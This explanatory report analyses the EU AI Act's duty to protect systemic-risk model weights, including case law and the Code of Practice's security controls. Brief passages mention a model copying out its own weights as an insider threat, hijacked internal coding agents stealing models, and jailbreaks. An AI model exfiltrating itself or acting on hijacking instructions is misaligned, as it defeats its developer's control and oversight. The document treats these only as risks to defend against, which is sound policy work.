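# Specifying Cybersecurity Protection for Systemic-Risk AI Models under the EU AI Act

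## The AI Act's rules for the most capable models, and why their weights need protecting

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions take effect in stages. Most of the Act regulates particular uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. One chapter regulates general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products like chatbots, and puts extra duties on the companies that develop the most capable ones. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces these duties, which are to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

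The cybersecurity duty is binding, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can now fine a company that breaches it. But the Act does not define "adequate". It does not list required controls, specify which class of attacker the protection has to stop, or set a test for compliance. Two companies could therefore spend very different amounts on security and both sincerely believe that they comply. Several other documents could make the duty more concrete, and they differ in legal force and content.

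### Which models the duty covers

The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, a model is a component that becomes a system when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. A chatbot is a system, and the cybersecurity duty applies to the model inside it.

A general-purpose model is one that shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Because this is hard to measure, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb. The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The rule has exceptions both above and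 below the threshold. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training used 10^24 operations, because it performs one narrow task. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The next category up is the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", or systemic-risk model for short. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, a model belongs to this category if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total.

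Engineers commonly estimate training computation as six times the number of parameters (the numbers that the model learns) times the number of tokens (the word fragments in its training data). By this estimate, a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters crosses the 10^25 threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens (6 × 400 billion × 4.2 trillion is roughly 10^25). Training it on 15 trillion tokens brings the total to 3.6 × 10^25. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of a training run at the threshold at tens of millions of euros, and counted only a handful of companies developing such models. The Commission has to adjust the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, but it is still 10^25 in the July 2026 text.

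A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so the regulator may hear of a model before training ends. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current Act, sets out the rest of the procedure. The developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the category. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risk, and factors such as the model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and with new reasons.

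The threshold triggers the cybersecurity duty but doesn't set the level of protection. A model trained with slightly more than 10^25 operations carries the same obligation of "adequate" protection as one trained with fifty times as many. Article 51 gives no guidance on whether the larger model needs more protection, or how much more.

### What weights are, and what a thief gets

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Strictly, they are the largest group of the model's parameters, but people in the field use the two words interchangeably. The weights hold nearly everything the developer paid for in the training run. The software that runs them is ordinary by comparison, and much of it is public. Anyone who copies the weights, and knows or can work out how the model is put together, can run the model.

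The size of the file is the number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one. Developers often use two bytes per parameter, so the hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model takes up 800 gigabytes. Using one byte makes each number less precise but halves the file to 400 gigabytes, usually with a small loss of quality. Either version fits on a portable drive. Copying the 800-gigabyte version over a network takes about 11 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and about 18 hours at 100 megabits per second, which gives the defender much more time to notice. Limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights therefore helps protect against theft over a network, but not against someone carrying the weights out on a drive.

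The theft of model weights is permanent, and the owner may not notice it because the original stays in place. A company that loses a password or an encryption key can replace it and make the stolen one useless. It cannot do this with stolen weights, because the copy works on any suitable hardware without contacting the developer, and the thief can duplicate it at almost no cost. Training a better model does not disable the stolen one, which loses its value only as it becomes outdated.

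The thief also escapes most of the safeguards. A developer running a model on its own servers can screen requests and answers for dangerous content, suspend abusive users, keep logs, and close loopholes when someone finds them. These safeguards are separate from the weights, so a stolen copy lacks them. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and a stolen copy retains that training. But someone who holds the weights can weaken the refusals with further training, as researchers have repeatedly done with open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download).

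The security duty differs from the other duties in Article 55 because a failure is harder to correct. A company can redo a poor evaluation or file an incident report late, but it can do little once its model's weights have been stolen. The Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the order affects only the company and the copies it controls.

The harm from theft depends on the model and the thief. A criminal group could rent the hardware needed to run the example model, which is something like a server with eight high-end AI chips, but offering the model to millions of users requires a data centre. If the model has no especially dangerous abilities, the developer bears most of the loss, in money and trade secrets. The harm to everyone else is also smaller if an open-weight model of similar ability is already public. The case for strong protection is therefore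 most compelling for models with dangerous abilities that no freely available model yet has. Recital 115, the part of the Act's preamble that explains the cybersecurity duty, mentions both theft and accidental leaks.

### Who is involved

The duty falls on the provider, meaning the company or other body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. It applies whether or not the provider charges for the model, and wherever the provider is based. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission's powers extend to OpenAI and Anthropic. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, whose mandate includes verifying that the provider has met its Article 55 duties. A representative that has reason to think the provider has not met them must resign and tell the AI Office why.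 This formally requires someone other than the provider to check the security of a systemic-risk model, but it is hard to see how a representative could do so without technical staff and access to the provider's systems. The duty also applies to providers of open-weight models. The Act exempts them from some paperwork for ordinary models, but not for models with systemic risk.

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers. Legally, the Act's references to the AI Office mean the Commission. Only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce much of the rest of the Act.

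Three recognised European bodies produce technical standards: CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. CEN and CENELEC run a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, where experts from industry, academia and society draft the standards. Commission officials attend some of its meetings as observers.

Independent evaluators are outside specialists who test models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers under the industry code of practice give a sufficient number of these evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with minimal safety restrictions. The evaluators test how a model behaves, so good results are not evidence that it is protected against theft. Their access can also add to the security problem, because one permitted form is an on-site installation, and each additional installation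 is another place to protect.

### Three ways to comply, with different legal effects

A provider can show compliance with Article 55 by following a code of practice or a harmonised standard, or by using other means that the provider itself has to justify.

The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 ("the Code") includes a commitment on protecting models from theft. Signing is voluntary, and the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* reports that most of the relevant providers have signed. A provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard appears. However, in recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act in July 2026 (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), EU lawmakers describe codes of practice as having "limited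 legal effect" and granting no presumption of conformity. The Commission can therefore find that a signatory's security falls short without first overturning a presumption in its favour.

The same amendment removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal act and give it general validity across the EU. The Commission now only publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. Article 55 still refers to providers who adhere to an "approved" code, although there is no longer a procedure for approving one. Presumably the word now covers a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, which is how recital 41 treats it.

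A harmonised standard carries more weight. It is a European standard that CEN, CENELEC or ETSI writes at the Commission's request. After publication, the Commission checks the standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, the law presumes that anyone who follows the standard meets the duties it covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this "presumption of conformity" in practice shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to show that a company does not comply. A standard that covered only model testing, for example, would create no presumption about model security.

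No harmonised standard for systemic-risk models exists today, so no provider can currently obtain the strongest legal protection that Article 55 offers. The standards now in progress are for high-risk AI systems, the Act's category for uses such as recruitment, law enforcement and medical devices. The Commission's request for these standards covers cybersecurity, but only for those systems. The work has run late, and in October 2025 CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to have key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC adopted one of the standards, EN 18286 on quality management, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). The Commission has delayed starting work on standards for general-purpose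 models because it wants to test the Code first, according to MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach...*.

The remaining option is to comply by other adequate means. A provider that does not follow the Code must demonstrate its own approach, which the Commission assesses. This option has no presumption of conformity and no agreed benchmark, although the Commission expects non-signatories to report how they intend to comply. The provider can design its security as it likes, but it alone must explain why the result is adequate.

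If the AI Office judged a code inadequate, the Commission could write binding common rules itself.

### Dates and fines

The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page gives the timetable. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that reach the market after that date, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, so for a year the duties were binding but the Commission could not punish breaches. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, but did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

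*Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure when turnover exceeds EUR 500 million, so a provider with a turnover of EUR 10 billion could be fined up to EUR 300 million. The European Commission has to find that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and the provider can contest the fine before the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. Because "adequate" is not defined, negligence could be difficult to show in a security case unless the failure was gross. Withholding information that the Commission has requested, or supplying misleading information, is a separate ground for a fine and is much easier to prove.

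When setting a fine, the Commission must take into account any commitments the provider made under a code of practice. Article 101 does not specify whether these should raise or lower the fine. Keeping them would presumably count in a provider's favour, and the Commission might cite them against a provider that ignored them.

The AI Office plans to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, which it prefers to fines as a first step. In these discussions, held since 2025, the Office and a provider talk about how the provider assesses and reduces risks. The Office keeps its formal powers, from requesting information to withdrawing a model from the market, for cases that the dialogues fail to resolve.

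## What the law means by adequate cybersecurity protection

A provider's binding duty to secure its model is set out in a single clause of the Act. Article 55(1)(d), as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, calls for "adequate" protection of the model and "the physical infrastructure of the model". Anyone applying the clause must start from its individual words, then read them with the Act's preamble and EU court rulings on similar duties in other laws.

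### The wording of the duty

Article 55 requires the provider to ensure an adequate level of protection, rather than to adopt particular measures. Buying well-regarded security products is therefore not enough to comply, because the level of protection will still be low if the provider configures them badly. "Adequate" also means less than complete. To make every theft a breach of the Act, lawmakers would have needed stronger wording, such as a duty to prevent unauthorised access.

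The most natural reading of "adequate" in Article 55 is "appropriate to the risk". Elsewhere the Act requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, and a lawyer could argue that the different word must have a different meaning. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) examines the two terms and compares other language versions. The German text weakens the lawyer's argument because it uses *angemessen* in both places, and all language versions of an EU law have equal authority. The German version of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, uses the same word in its article on security. Reading "adequate" as "appropriate to the risk" therefore makes the case law on data protection relevant.

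The relevant risk is the risk to the public. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, the Act defines systemic risk as risk that is specific to these models' high-impact capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition does not cover the provider's own commercial losses, so a model worth billions to its developer could still need only moderate protection under Article 55 if its theft would do little harm to anyone else.

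Article 55 does not mention weights, so the scope of "the model" is not entirely clear. In practice it must include the weights and any compressed copies. According to the European Commission's *Recital 114* page, the duty applies whether the provider offers the model on its own or embeds it in a system or product, so a company that sells only a finished chatbot still has to protect the model inside.

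The Act does not define "physical infrastructure of the model" either. The phrase clearly includes the servers that store and run the weights. Rented machines should count too, because the phrase refers to the infrastructure of the model, not of the provider. An engineer's laptop is not normally part of that infrastructure, but it arguably becomes so if the engineer saves a copy of the weights on it. A failure of the power supply or cooling can stop the model from running, but it does not by itself give anyone else a copy. If the aim is to prevent systemic risk, this equipment matters mainly where an attacker could use it to reach the servers.

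### What the recitals add, and how much they count

EU laws begin with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain the reasons for the binding articles. The European Commission's *Recital 115* page gives the fullest account of what lawmakers had in mind for model security. It lists six things that protection should "duly consider":

- accidental leakage, as when an engineer uploads the weights to a public website by mistake
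- unauthorised release, as when an employee publishes them on purpose
- circumvention of safety measures
- cyberattacks
- unauthorised access, which might mean a contractor opening files that the job does not require
- theft of the model

The first two can happen without an outside attacker, so a provider that defends only against intruders from the internet has overlooked part of what lawmakers wanted it to consider.

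The recital also states that securing model weights, algorithms, servers and data sets "could" facilitate the protection. This would be done through operational security, cybersecurity policies, established technical solutions, and digital and physical access controls, all appropriate to the circumstances and risks. The mention of physical access controls settles one doubt about Article 55, where "cybersecurity protection" for buildings and machines might otherwise have meant protection against hacking alone.

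Circumvention of safety measures fits awkwardly with the rest. It could mean an intruder switching off the filters on a provider's servers, which is a security breach, or it could mean a jailbreak, a prompt that persuades a model to answer a request it should refuse. A jailbreak requires only an ordinary account and leaves the weights in place. If Article 55(1)(d) covers jailbreaks, the cybersecurity duty also applies to much of the model's behaviour. But the separate duty in Article 55(1)(b), to assess and mitigate systemic risks, already covers dangerous misuse through the normal interface. It seems better to deal with ordinary jailbreaks under that duty, and to apply the cybersecurity duty when someone tampers with the safeguards themselves.

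General EU law limits how much weight the recital can carry. In *Nilsson & Ors* (1998), a Swedish court asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) whether a directive's preamble allowed national exceptions to its articles. According to the summary of the ruling in the CJEU's *Case C-162/97*, a preamble "has no binding legal force" and cannot justify departing from the act's provisions. Courts do, however, use recitals to work out the purpose of ambiguous provisions, so the recital may help them interpret "adequate", which is very ambiguous.

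The Commission can cite recital 115 to show that a provider should have considered insiders and accidental leaks. It would have a much weaker case if it fined a provider solely for failing to protect a data set, since Article 55 covers only the model and its physical infrastructure. The recital also calls for protection "if appropriate, along the entire model lifecycle", but a provider could not use "if appropriate" to avoid a duty that Article 55 imposes without conditions.

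### A different duty from the one for high-risk systems

Article 15(5) of the Act sets a separate cybersecurity rule that is easy to confuse with Article 55(1)(d). According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, it applies to high-risk AI systems and requires them to resist outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to alter the systems' "use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, the provider's safeguards must address threats including data poisoning (corrupting the training data), model poisoning (corrupting a pre-trained component), adversarial examples (inputs designed to cause a mistake), confidentiality attacks and flaws in the model.

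*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) distinguishes the two duties by what they protect. Article 15 concerns how a system behaves when someone interferes with it, while Article 55(1)(d) concerns theft of the model and unauthorised access to it. For example, if someone poisons the training data of software that ranks job applicants so that it favours certain candidates, they have attacked its behaviour, and Article 15(5) applies. If someone instead copies the model's weights from a server, the rankings don't change, but the theft falls under the provider's duty in Article 55(1)(d) if the underlying model is a systemic-risk model.

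The boundary between Article 15(5) and Article 55 is not always clear. "Confidentiality attacks" in Article 15(5) can include attempts to extract information about a model, and a saboteur who alters the weights of a systemic-risk model has damaged the asset that Article 55 protects. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, make the boundary less clear still. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that attackers may hijack agents inside AI companies to steal models and code, with the agent acting in effect as a trusted insider. Such an attack manipulates an AI system's behaviour in order to steal a model's weights. An internal coding agent will usually not be a high-risk system under the Act, so Article 15(5) would not apply to it. The provider would still have to consider the attack under Article 55(1)(d), because the agent offers a route to the model.

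Article 15(5) is the more specific provision because it names types of attack, and a European standard to support it is in preparation, but it sets no minimum level of protection. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on how to assess robustness under the Act, criticises Article 15 for setting general objectives without metrics or acceptability thresholds. If Article 55 used the wording of Article 15(5), providers would know more about which attacks to consider, but not how capable an attacker they must be able to stop.

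### How other EU laws judge security

Earlier EU laws that impose security duties usually give more guidance than the AI Act does. Article 32 of the GDPR, for example, requires "a level of security appropriate to the risk" and lists what an organisation must take into account: the state of the art, the cost of implementation, the nature and purposes of the data processing, and the likelihood and severity of harm to people.

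Article 21 of NIS2, the EU's directive on cybersecurity in important sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure, uses a similar formula. It adds relevant standards, the organisation's size and exposure to risk, and the social and economic impact of an incident to the factors to consider. It also lists ten areas that every covered organisation must address at a minimum, including incident handling, supply chains, encryption and access control.

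The Cyber Resilience Act regulates products rather than organisations. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), it covers in principle all "products with digital elements", meaning software and hardware together with their remote data processing. Manufacturers must achieve a level of cybersecurity appropriate to the risks and also meet a list of requirements. One requirement, which is close to a fixed rule, is that a product must not go on sale with known exploitable vulnerabilities.

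| Provision | What it protects | Factors or minimum content |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55(1)(d) | A systemic-risk model and its physical infrastructure | None in the article; recital 115 refers to circumstances and risks |
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | The use, outputs and performance of high-risk systems | Circumstances and risks; a list of attack types |
| GDPR, Article 32 | Personal data | State of the art, cost, nature and purposes of processing, likelihood, severity |
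| NIS2, Article 21 | Networks and information systems of covered organisations | State of the art, standards, cost, size, exposure, likelihood, severity; ten minimum areas |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Annex I | Products with digital elements | Risk assessment; a list of product requirements |

The most useful court ruling comes from a GDPR case, *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (CJEU, C-340/21, 2023). On 15 July 2019 the media revealed that attackers had broken into the computer system of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and published personal data online. The attack affected more than six million people. One of them sued for 1,000 leva (about EUR 510), and the Bulgarian Supreme Administrative Court asked the CJEU whether the breach alone showed that the agency's security had been inappropriate.

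The Court held that a breach alone does not prove that an organisation's security measures were inappropriate. The GDPR is designed to manage risk rather than eliminate it, and an organisation must have the chance to show that its measures were appropriate. A judge should first identify the possible breaches, how likely they were and how much harm they could do, and then check whether the measures suited those risks, given the state of the art, the cost and the nature of the processing. The judge must examine what the measures were, how staff applied them and what effect they had in practice, and cannot rely on the organisation's plans alone.

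Much of this reasoning should carry over to Article 55, under which providers must also ensure a level of protection and are also expected to demonstrate compliance. If someone steals a model's weights through an employee account protected only by a password, the theft does not prove that the security was inadequate. But the provider would struggle to justify the absence of a second login check, which costs little and is long established. If a foreign intelligence service instead gets in through a previously unknown flaw in the servers' hardware, the outcome depends on whether the provider should have prepared for that kind of attacker. The two-stage test does not settle this. A judge can consider how likely and how severe such an attack would be, but somebody still has to decide how much of the risk is acceptable.

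The ruling on the burden of proof transfers less easily to the AI Act. In the Bulgarian case, the Court required the organisation to prove that its measures were appropriate because the GDPR expressly makes organisations accountable. The case was also a victim's claim for damages, whereas a fine under the AI Act is a penalty that depends on intent or negligence. However, a provider that relies on its own means of compliance must demonstrate that they are adequate. A sensible division would require the provider to produce evidence of its security and the Commission to prove an infringement before fining it.

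Another difficulty is that Article 55 does not mention cost. Proportionality is a general principle of EU law, so a provider could probably still argue that a measure was too expensive for the protection it offered. But it would need to count harm to other people as well as its own losses. Suppose a model is worth EUR 500 million to its developer and has a 1% chance of being stolen each year. The developer's expected loss is EUR 5 million a year, so it would not pay EUR 20 million a year to remove the risk. If the theft would also cause EUR 5 billion of harm to other people, the total expected loss is EUR 55 million a year and the same spending is worthwhile. These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate the real ones with much confidence, but they show why a provider's ordinary business judgement may lead to too little security.

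The Cyber Resilience Act is a poorer template for this duty. Its rule against known exploitable vulnerabilities makes sense for software that the maker can repair, but it works less well for weaknesses in an AI model's behaviour, as Garberding (2026) explains in a presentation on the Cyber Resilience Act and AI. External filters take hours to add but leave the underlying weakness in place, further training takes days and reduces the risk without removing it, and full retraining takes weeks or months. The rule could keep every large model off the market if it were applied literally to jailbreaks.

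According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 77* page, a high-risk AI system that is covered by the Cyber Resilience Act and fulfils that law's essential requirements counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. Article 55 has no equivalent provision for systemic-risk models.

### Open standard or fixed standard

The best argument for leaving "adequate" undefined is that models and the attacks on them vary too much for one rule. Two models can cross the same computation threshold even though only one has dangerous abilities that no public model matches. A fixed list of controls would require too little for that model or too much for the other. It would also become outdated, since changing EU legislation takes years and attackers can change their methods in days. Companies that have a list also tend to work through it even when their own engineers know of a more serious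 weakness that is not on it.

The argument for a fixed standard starts from the fact that open standards usually acquire their meaning slowly, through disputes. The GDPR began to apply in May 2018, and the Bulgarian ruling came in December 2023. *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024), a commentary on the case, calls it the first judgment specifically about those requirements. A basic answer therefore took more than five years, even under a law that applies to a vast number of organisations. Article 55 applies to only a handful of companies, so there will be fewer cases, and the ones most likely to clarify the duty will follow thefts that nobody can reverse. With a fixed standard, providers would know what to do before the first theft. It would also be fairer to them, because a company facing a fine of up to 3% of its turnover should be able to find out beforehand what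 the law requires. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, an article on applying the Act's risk-based rules, likewise calls for further guidance and for delegated acts, which are binding rules that the Commission adopts under powers a law gives it.

The case for a fixed element seems stronger, but mainly for fixing the required result. Objections about ageing and variety apply fully to a list of controls, but they are less persuasive against a rule that specifies which class of attacker a model with certain abilities must withstand and lets the provider choose the methods. NIS2 already combines an open level of security with a compulsory minimum, so this approach would not be unusual in EU law.

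### Two borderline cases

Someone can copy many of a model's abilities without access to its weights. The method, usually called distillation, is to send the model a very large number of questions and train another model on the answers. Ten million answers of 1,000 tokens each come to 10 billion tokens, which would cost EUR 100,000 at a hypothetical price of EUR 10 per million tokens. A developer might train a large model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens, more than a thousand times as many. However, the copier needs a fairly capable model to begin with, and the resulting imitation is usually incomplete.

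Imitating a model by collecting its answers can reasonably be treated as a security matter. Nolte and colleagues discuss model extraction alongside model theft as a cybersecurity issue, and recital 115 refers to theft without limiting it to the copying of files. The imitation also runs outside the original provider's control. But a customer who asks questions and keeps the answers has not broken into anything or damaged the model or its servers, and the recital does not name "abilities" among its assets. The customer also receives only the answers that the provider's filters let through, whereas a thief with the weights can try to remove the restrictions.

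The more defensible line depends on how access was gained. Large-scale querying from an ordinary paid account probably falls outside Article 55(1)(d), even if it violates the terms of service. Querying through stolen login details or a bypassed access limit is unauthorised access, which recital 115 lists, and the provider should guard against it. Thousands of accounts opened under false names fall in between. Where the copied abilities are dangerous, the exact line matters less, because the duty to mitigate systemic risks applies anyway. A provider of such a model would be wise to limit query volume and check for coordinated accounts, whichever part of Article 55 requires it.

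The other case is the theft of training methods without the weights. The thief might take the recipe for mixing training data, or an unpublished technique that makes training more efficient. If the technique halves the computation needed, a model that would have taken 10^25 operations takes 5 × 10^24, and the thief's version falls below the systemic-risk threshold. The theft could therefore have real consequences for the public. But the thief still needs chips, data and time, and the new model may differ from the original.

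Recital 115 mentions algorithms and data sets only as things whose security could help protect the model. The binding text covers the model and its physical infrastructure, and a recital cannot add a third item. On this reading, the theft of a training recipe does not by itself engage Article 55(1)(d), but the theft of code does if it helps someone run the weights or find a way to access them. Trade-secret law already gives the developer a claim against someone who steals the recipe. The theft of a recipe may also be evidence that the weights were at risk. If the provider kept both on the same network behind the same access controls, the AI Office would have good reason to ask why the intruder could not have taken the weights too.

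## How the code of practice turns the duty into a security goal and a list of controls

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out ten commitments for providers of systemic-risk models. Commitment 6, which covers security, repeats the Act's requirement of an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection". It also requires, as Article 55 does not, that this protection keep the systemic risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft at an acceptable level. Each provider writes its own criteria for what is acceptable.

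To meet Commitment 6, a signatory must specify which attackers its security should stop (Measure 6.1) and adopt the security measures needed to stop them (Measure 6.2). These measures must include the controls in Appendix 4 or equivalents. The commitment exempts models less capable than one already available for download, and it lasts until the provider publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

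### Naming the attackers

The Code calls the provider's statement about attackers its Security Goal. The goal must cover "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors", and the provider must take account of its models' current and expected capabilities. The Code introduces the list of attackers with "including", which its glossary defines as setting a minimum, so a provider may add attackers but may not omit any of these.

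The glossary describes the outside attacker as a non-state group with roughly the skills of ten experienced security professionals, which spends several months and up to EUR 1 million on the operation. The group already has major attack infrastructure but starts with no access to the company. This description closely matches the third of five attacker classes used by RAND, a US research organisation.

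EUR 1 million is a plausible budget for a criminal gang, but training a model at the 10^25 threshold costs tens of millions of euros. A thief could therefore spend several times the glossary's figure and still pay far less than the developer did.

Insider threats come from people or AI systems with access to sensitive company resources. The glossary's examples are senior managers, senior researchers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and a model that copies out its own weights. Accidental leaks also count as insider threats, so the Security Goal must cover the two dangers in recital 115 that don't require an outside attacker.

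The phrase "other expected threat actors" leaves the most room for disagreement. State intelligence services are the obvious candidates, since the definition of non-state threats excludes them. But the Code does not explain whose expectation counts, or how likely an attack must be to count as expected. If a provider wrote that it expects only criminals and insiders, the AI Office would have to argue that a reasonable provider with such a capable model would have expected others too.

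### How the list of controls works

Appendix 4 lists 25 objectives in five groups, with one or more measures for achieving each objective. For example, to reduce the risk from social engineering (tricking staff into giving access), it lists email filters that catch suspicious links and attachments. A provider may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it may not drop the objective.

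Providers can introduce the controls in stages as a model becomes more capable, but they must plan the stages in advance. Measure 1.1 requires each provider to describe the safety and security measures it would need at each level of risk it has defined, and to estimate when its models will reach a higher level. A provider that expects to have a model with dangerous hacking abilities in six months has that long to prepare. Appendix 4 does not assign any control to a particular stage, so the provider chooses the order.

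### Protecting the network and the stored weights

The first group, Appendix 4.1, consists of controls that most large companies already have. Staff must log in with a second check as well as a password. Devices must identify themselves through the 802.1X standard before they can join the network. The network must follow "zero trust" principles, which means checking every access request, even those from inside the company. The company must also set rules for portable drives and update its software regularly. These controls matter because attackers often start with one employee's stolen login and move from machine to machine, and rarely begin at the server that holds the weights.

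Appendix 4.2 lists controls that protect the model's weights. The provider must keep a secure internal registry of every device and location that stores them. A large developer may have copies in several data centres, along with backups, compressed versions and test installations, and it cannot protect or delete a copy it has forgotten. The next control helps detect copies made in secret, which a registry alone would not reveal. It requires access management on every device that stores weights and an alert when anyone copies them to a device the company does not manage.

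The provider must also encrypt weights in storage and in transit, with "at least 256-bit security". A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, so a machine that tried a billion billion keys per second would need around 10^51 years to find the right one. An attacker is therefore more likely to try to steal the key. Many ordinary internet connections fall short of the requirement because they agree their keys by a method that offers only about 128-bit security. To comply literally when sending weights, a provider would have to use a stronger method or encrypt the file separately first.

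The code lists a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) as the place to store the keys. A TPM is a security chip that can hold a key without exposing it to the rest of the computer. It can also withhold a key if someone has altered the software that starts the machine. A thief who removes the drive gets only encrypted data, because the chip stays behind in the server.

A model's weights must be decrypted before it can run. The Code therefore allows decryption only for legitimate use, and only into non-persistent memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. This requires some care, because operating systems sometimes write the contents of memory to a drive, for instance after a crash. While the model is running, an intruder with full control of the server could still read the weights from its memory. To address this, the Code lists confidential computing, which runs software in a protected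 area of the hardware. The last control in the group restricts entry to data centres and requires regular inspections for unauthorised people and devices.

### Controlling the software and people that reach the weights

Some software and some employees need access to the weights for the model to work. Appendix 4.3 requires the provider to authorise each of them explicitly and check the authorisations at least every six months. Security staff or automated tools must review the software for flaws, and the provider must make it harder to extract weights through the interfaces that give this access.

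One listed method for this is to limit the rate of output. If the interface can send only one megabyte per second, an 800-gigabyte file of weights takes more than nine days to copy, and the security team is much more likely to notice. The limit has to apply to each route out of the system. A thief who can use 100 routes at once can copy the file in just over two hours.

The Code also requires providers to limit the number of people who can access the weights without going through a hardened interface. It sets no maximum, and it does not require two-person control, under which no employee can copy or export weights without a colleague's approval. The omission is surprising because the definition of insider threats includes senior managers and senior researchers, who are the most likely to have legitimate access. A provider could still need two-person control to meet its Security Goal, but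 it would have to decide that itself.

### Insiders, including the model

Appendix 4.4 first requires background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights. The rules on independent evaluators preserve this requirement, so a provider may have to check outside testers before giving them deep access. Staff must also receive training in recognising and reporting insider threats.

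The Code also treats the model as a possible insider. To stop a model from copying itself out, it lists a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks the model can reach. Sandboxes suit a model being tested better than a coding agent working inside the company, because a useful coding agent needs access to real files and tools, and each permission weakens the isolation. An attacker who hijacks the agent gets the same permissions, which is the danger that Gardhouse and colleagues describe. The rule in Appendix 4.3 that only required software may reach the weights is probably the more important protection here.

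The last control in the group is to check training data for signs of tampering. This helps protect the model against sabotage, but it doesn't stop someone from copying the data.

### Checking that the controls work

Appendix 4.5 covers assurance. It requires monitoring tools on all networks and devices, a security team that responds to their alerts, and a secure channel for outsiders to report flaws. It also lists competitive bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding weaknesses, and periodic integrity tests of staff, which might include a staged attempt at bribery.

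Red-teaming, in which security specialists attack the provider with its permission, gives the most direct evidence of whether the provider meets the Security Goal. An exercise could follow the glossary's description of an outside attacker, with ten professionals, several months and EUR 1 million. If such a team copied a decoy file from the servers that hold the weights, the provider would know that it had missed the goal. A failed attempt would be weaker evidence that it had met the goal, since another team might have found a way in. The Code calls for "frequent" red-teaming, "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks", but does not require an exercise on this scale.

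Independent security reviews are also conditional. The code's objective is external validation "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the provider makes the initial judgement about its own expertise. A company with a large security department could conclude that it needs no outside review, although its staff may share the same blind spots.

### Replacing a listed measure

A provider that runs its model on thousands of servers may not want to manage a separate key in each server's TPM. It can instead keep the keys in a few hardware security modules, which are dedicated, tamper-resistant machines for storing and using keys. A server that needs the weights must prove its identity and show that it is running approved software before a central service gives it a temporary key.

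This arrangement must prevent unauthorised access to the weights in transit and in storage. A thief who steals a drive gets only encrypted data, because the key was never on it. Someone who intercepts a transfer also gets only encrypted data. An unknown machine that requests a key is refused.

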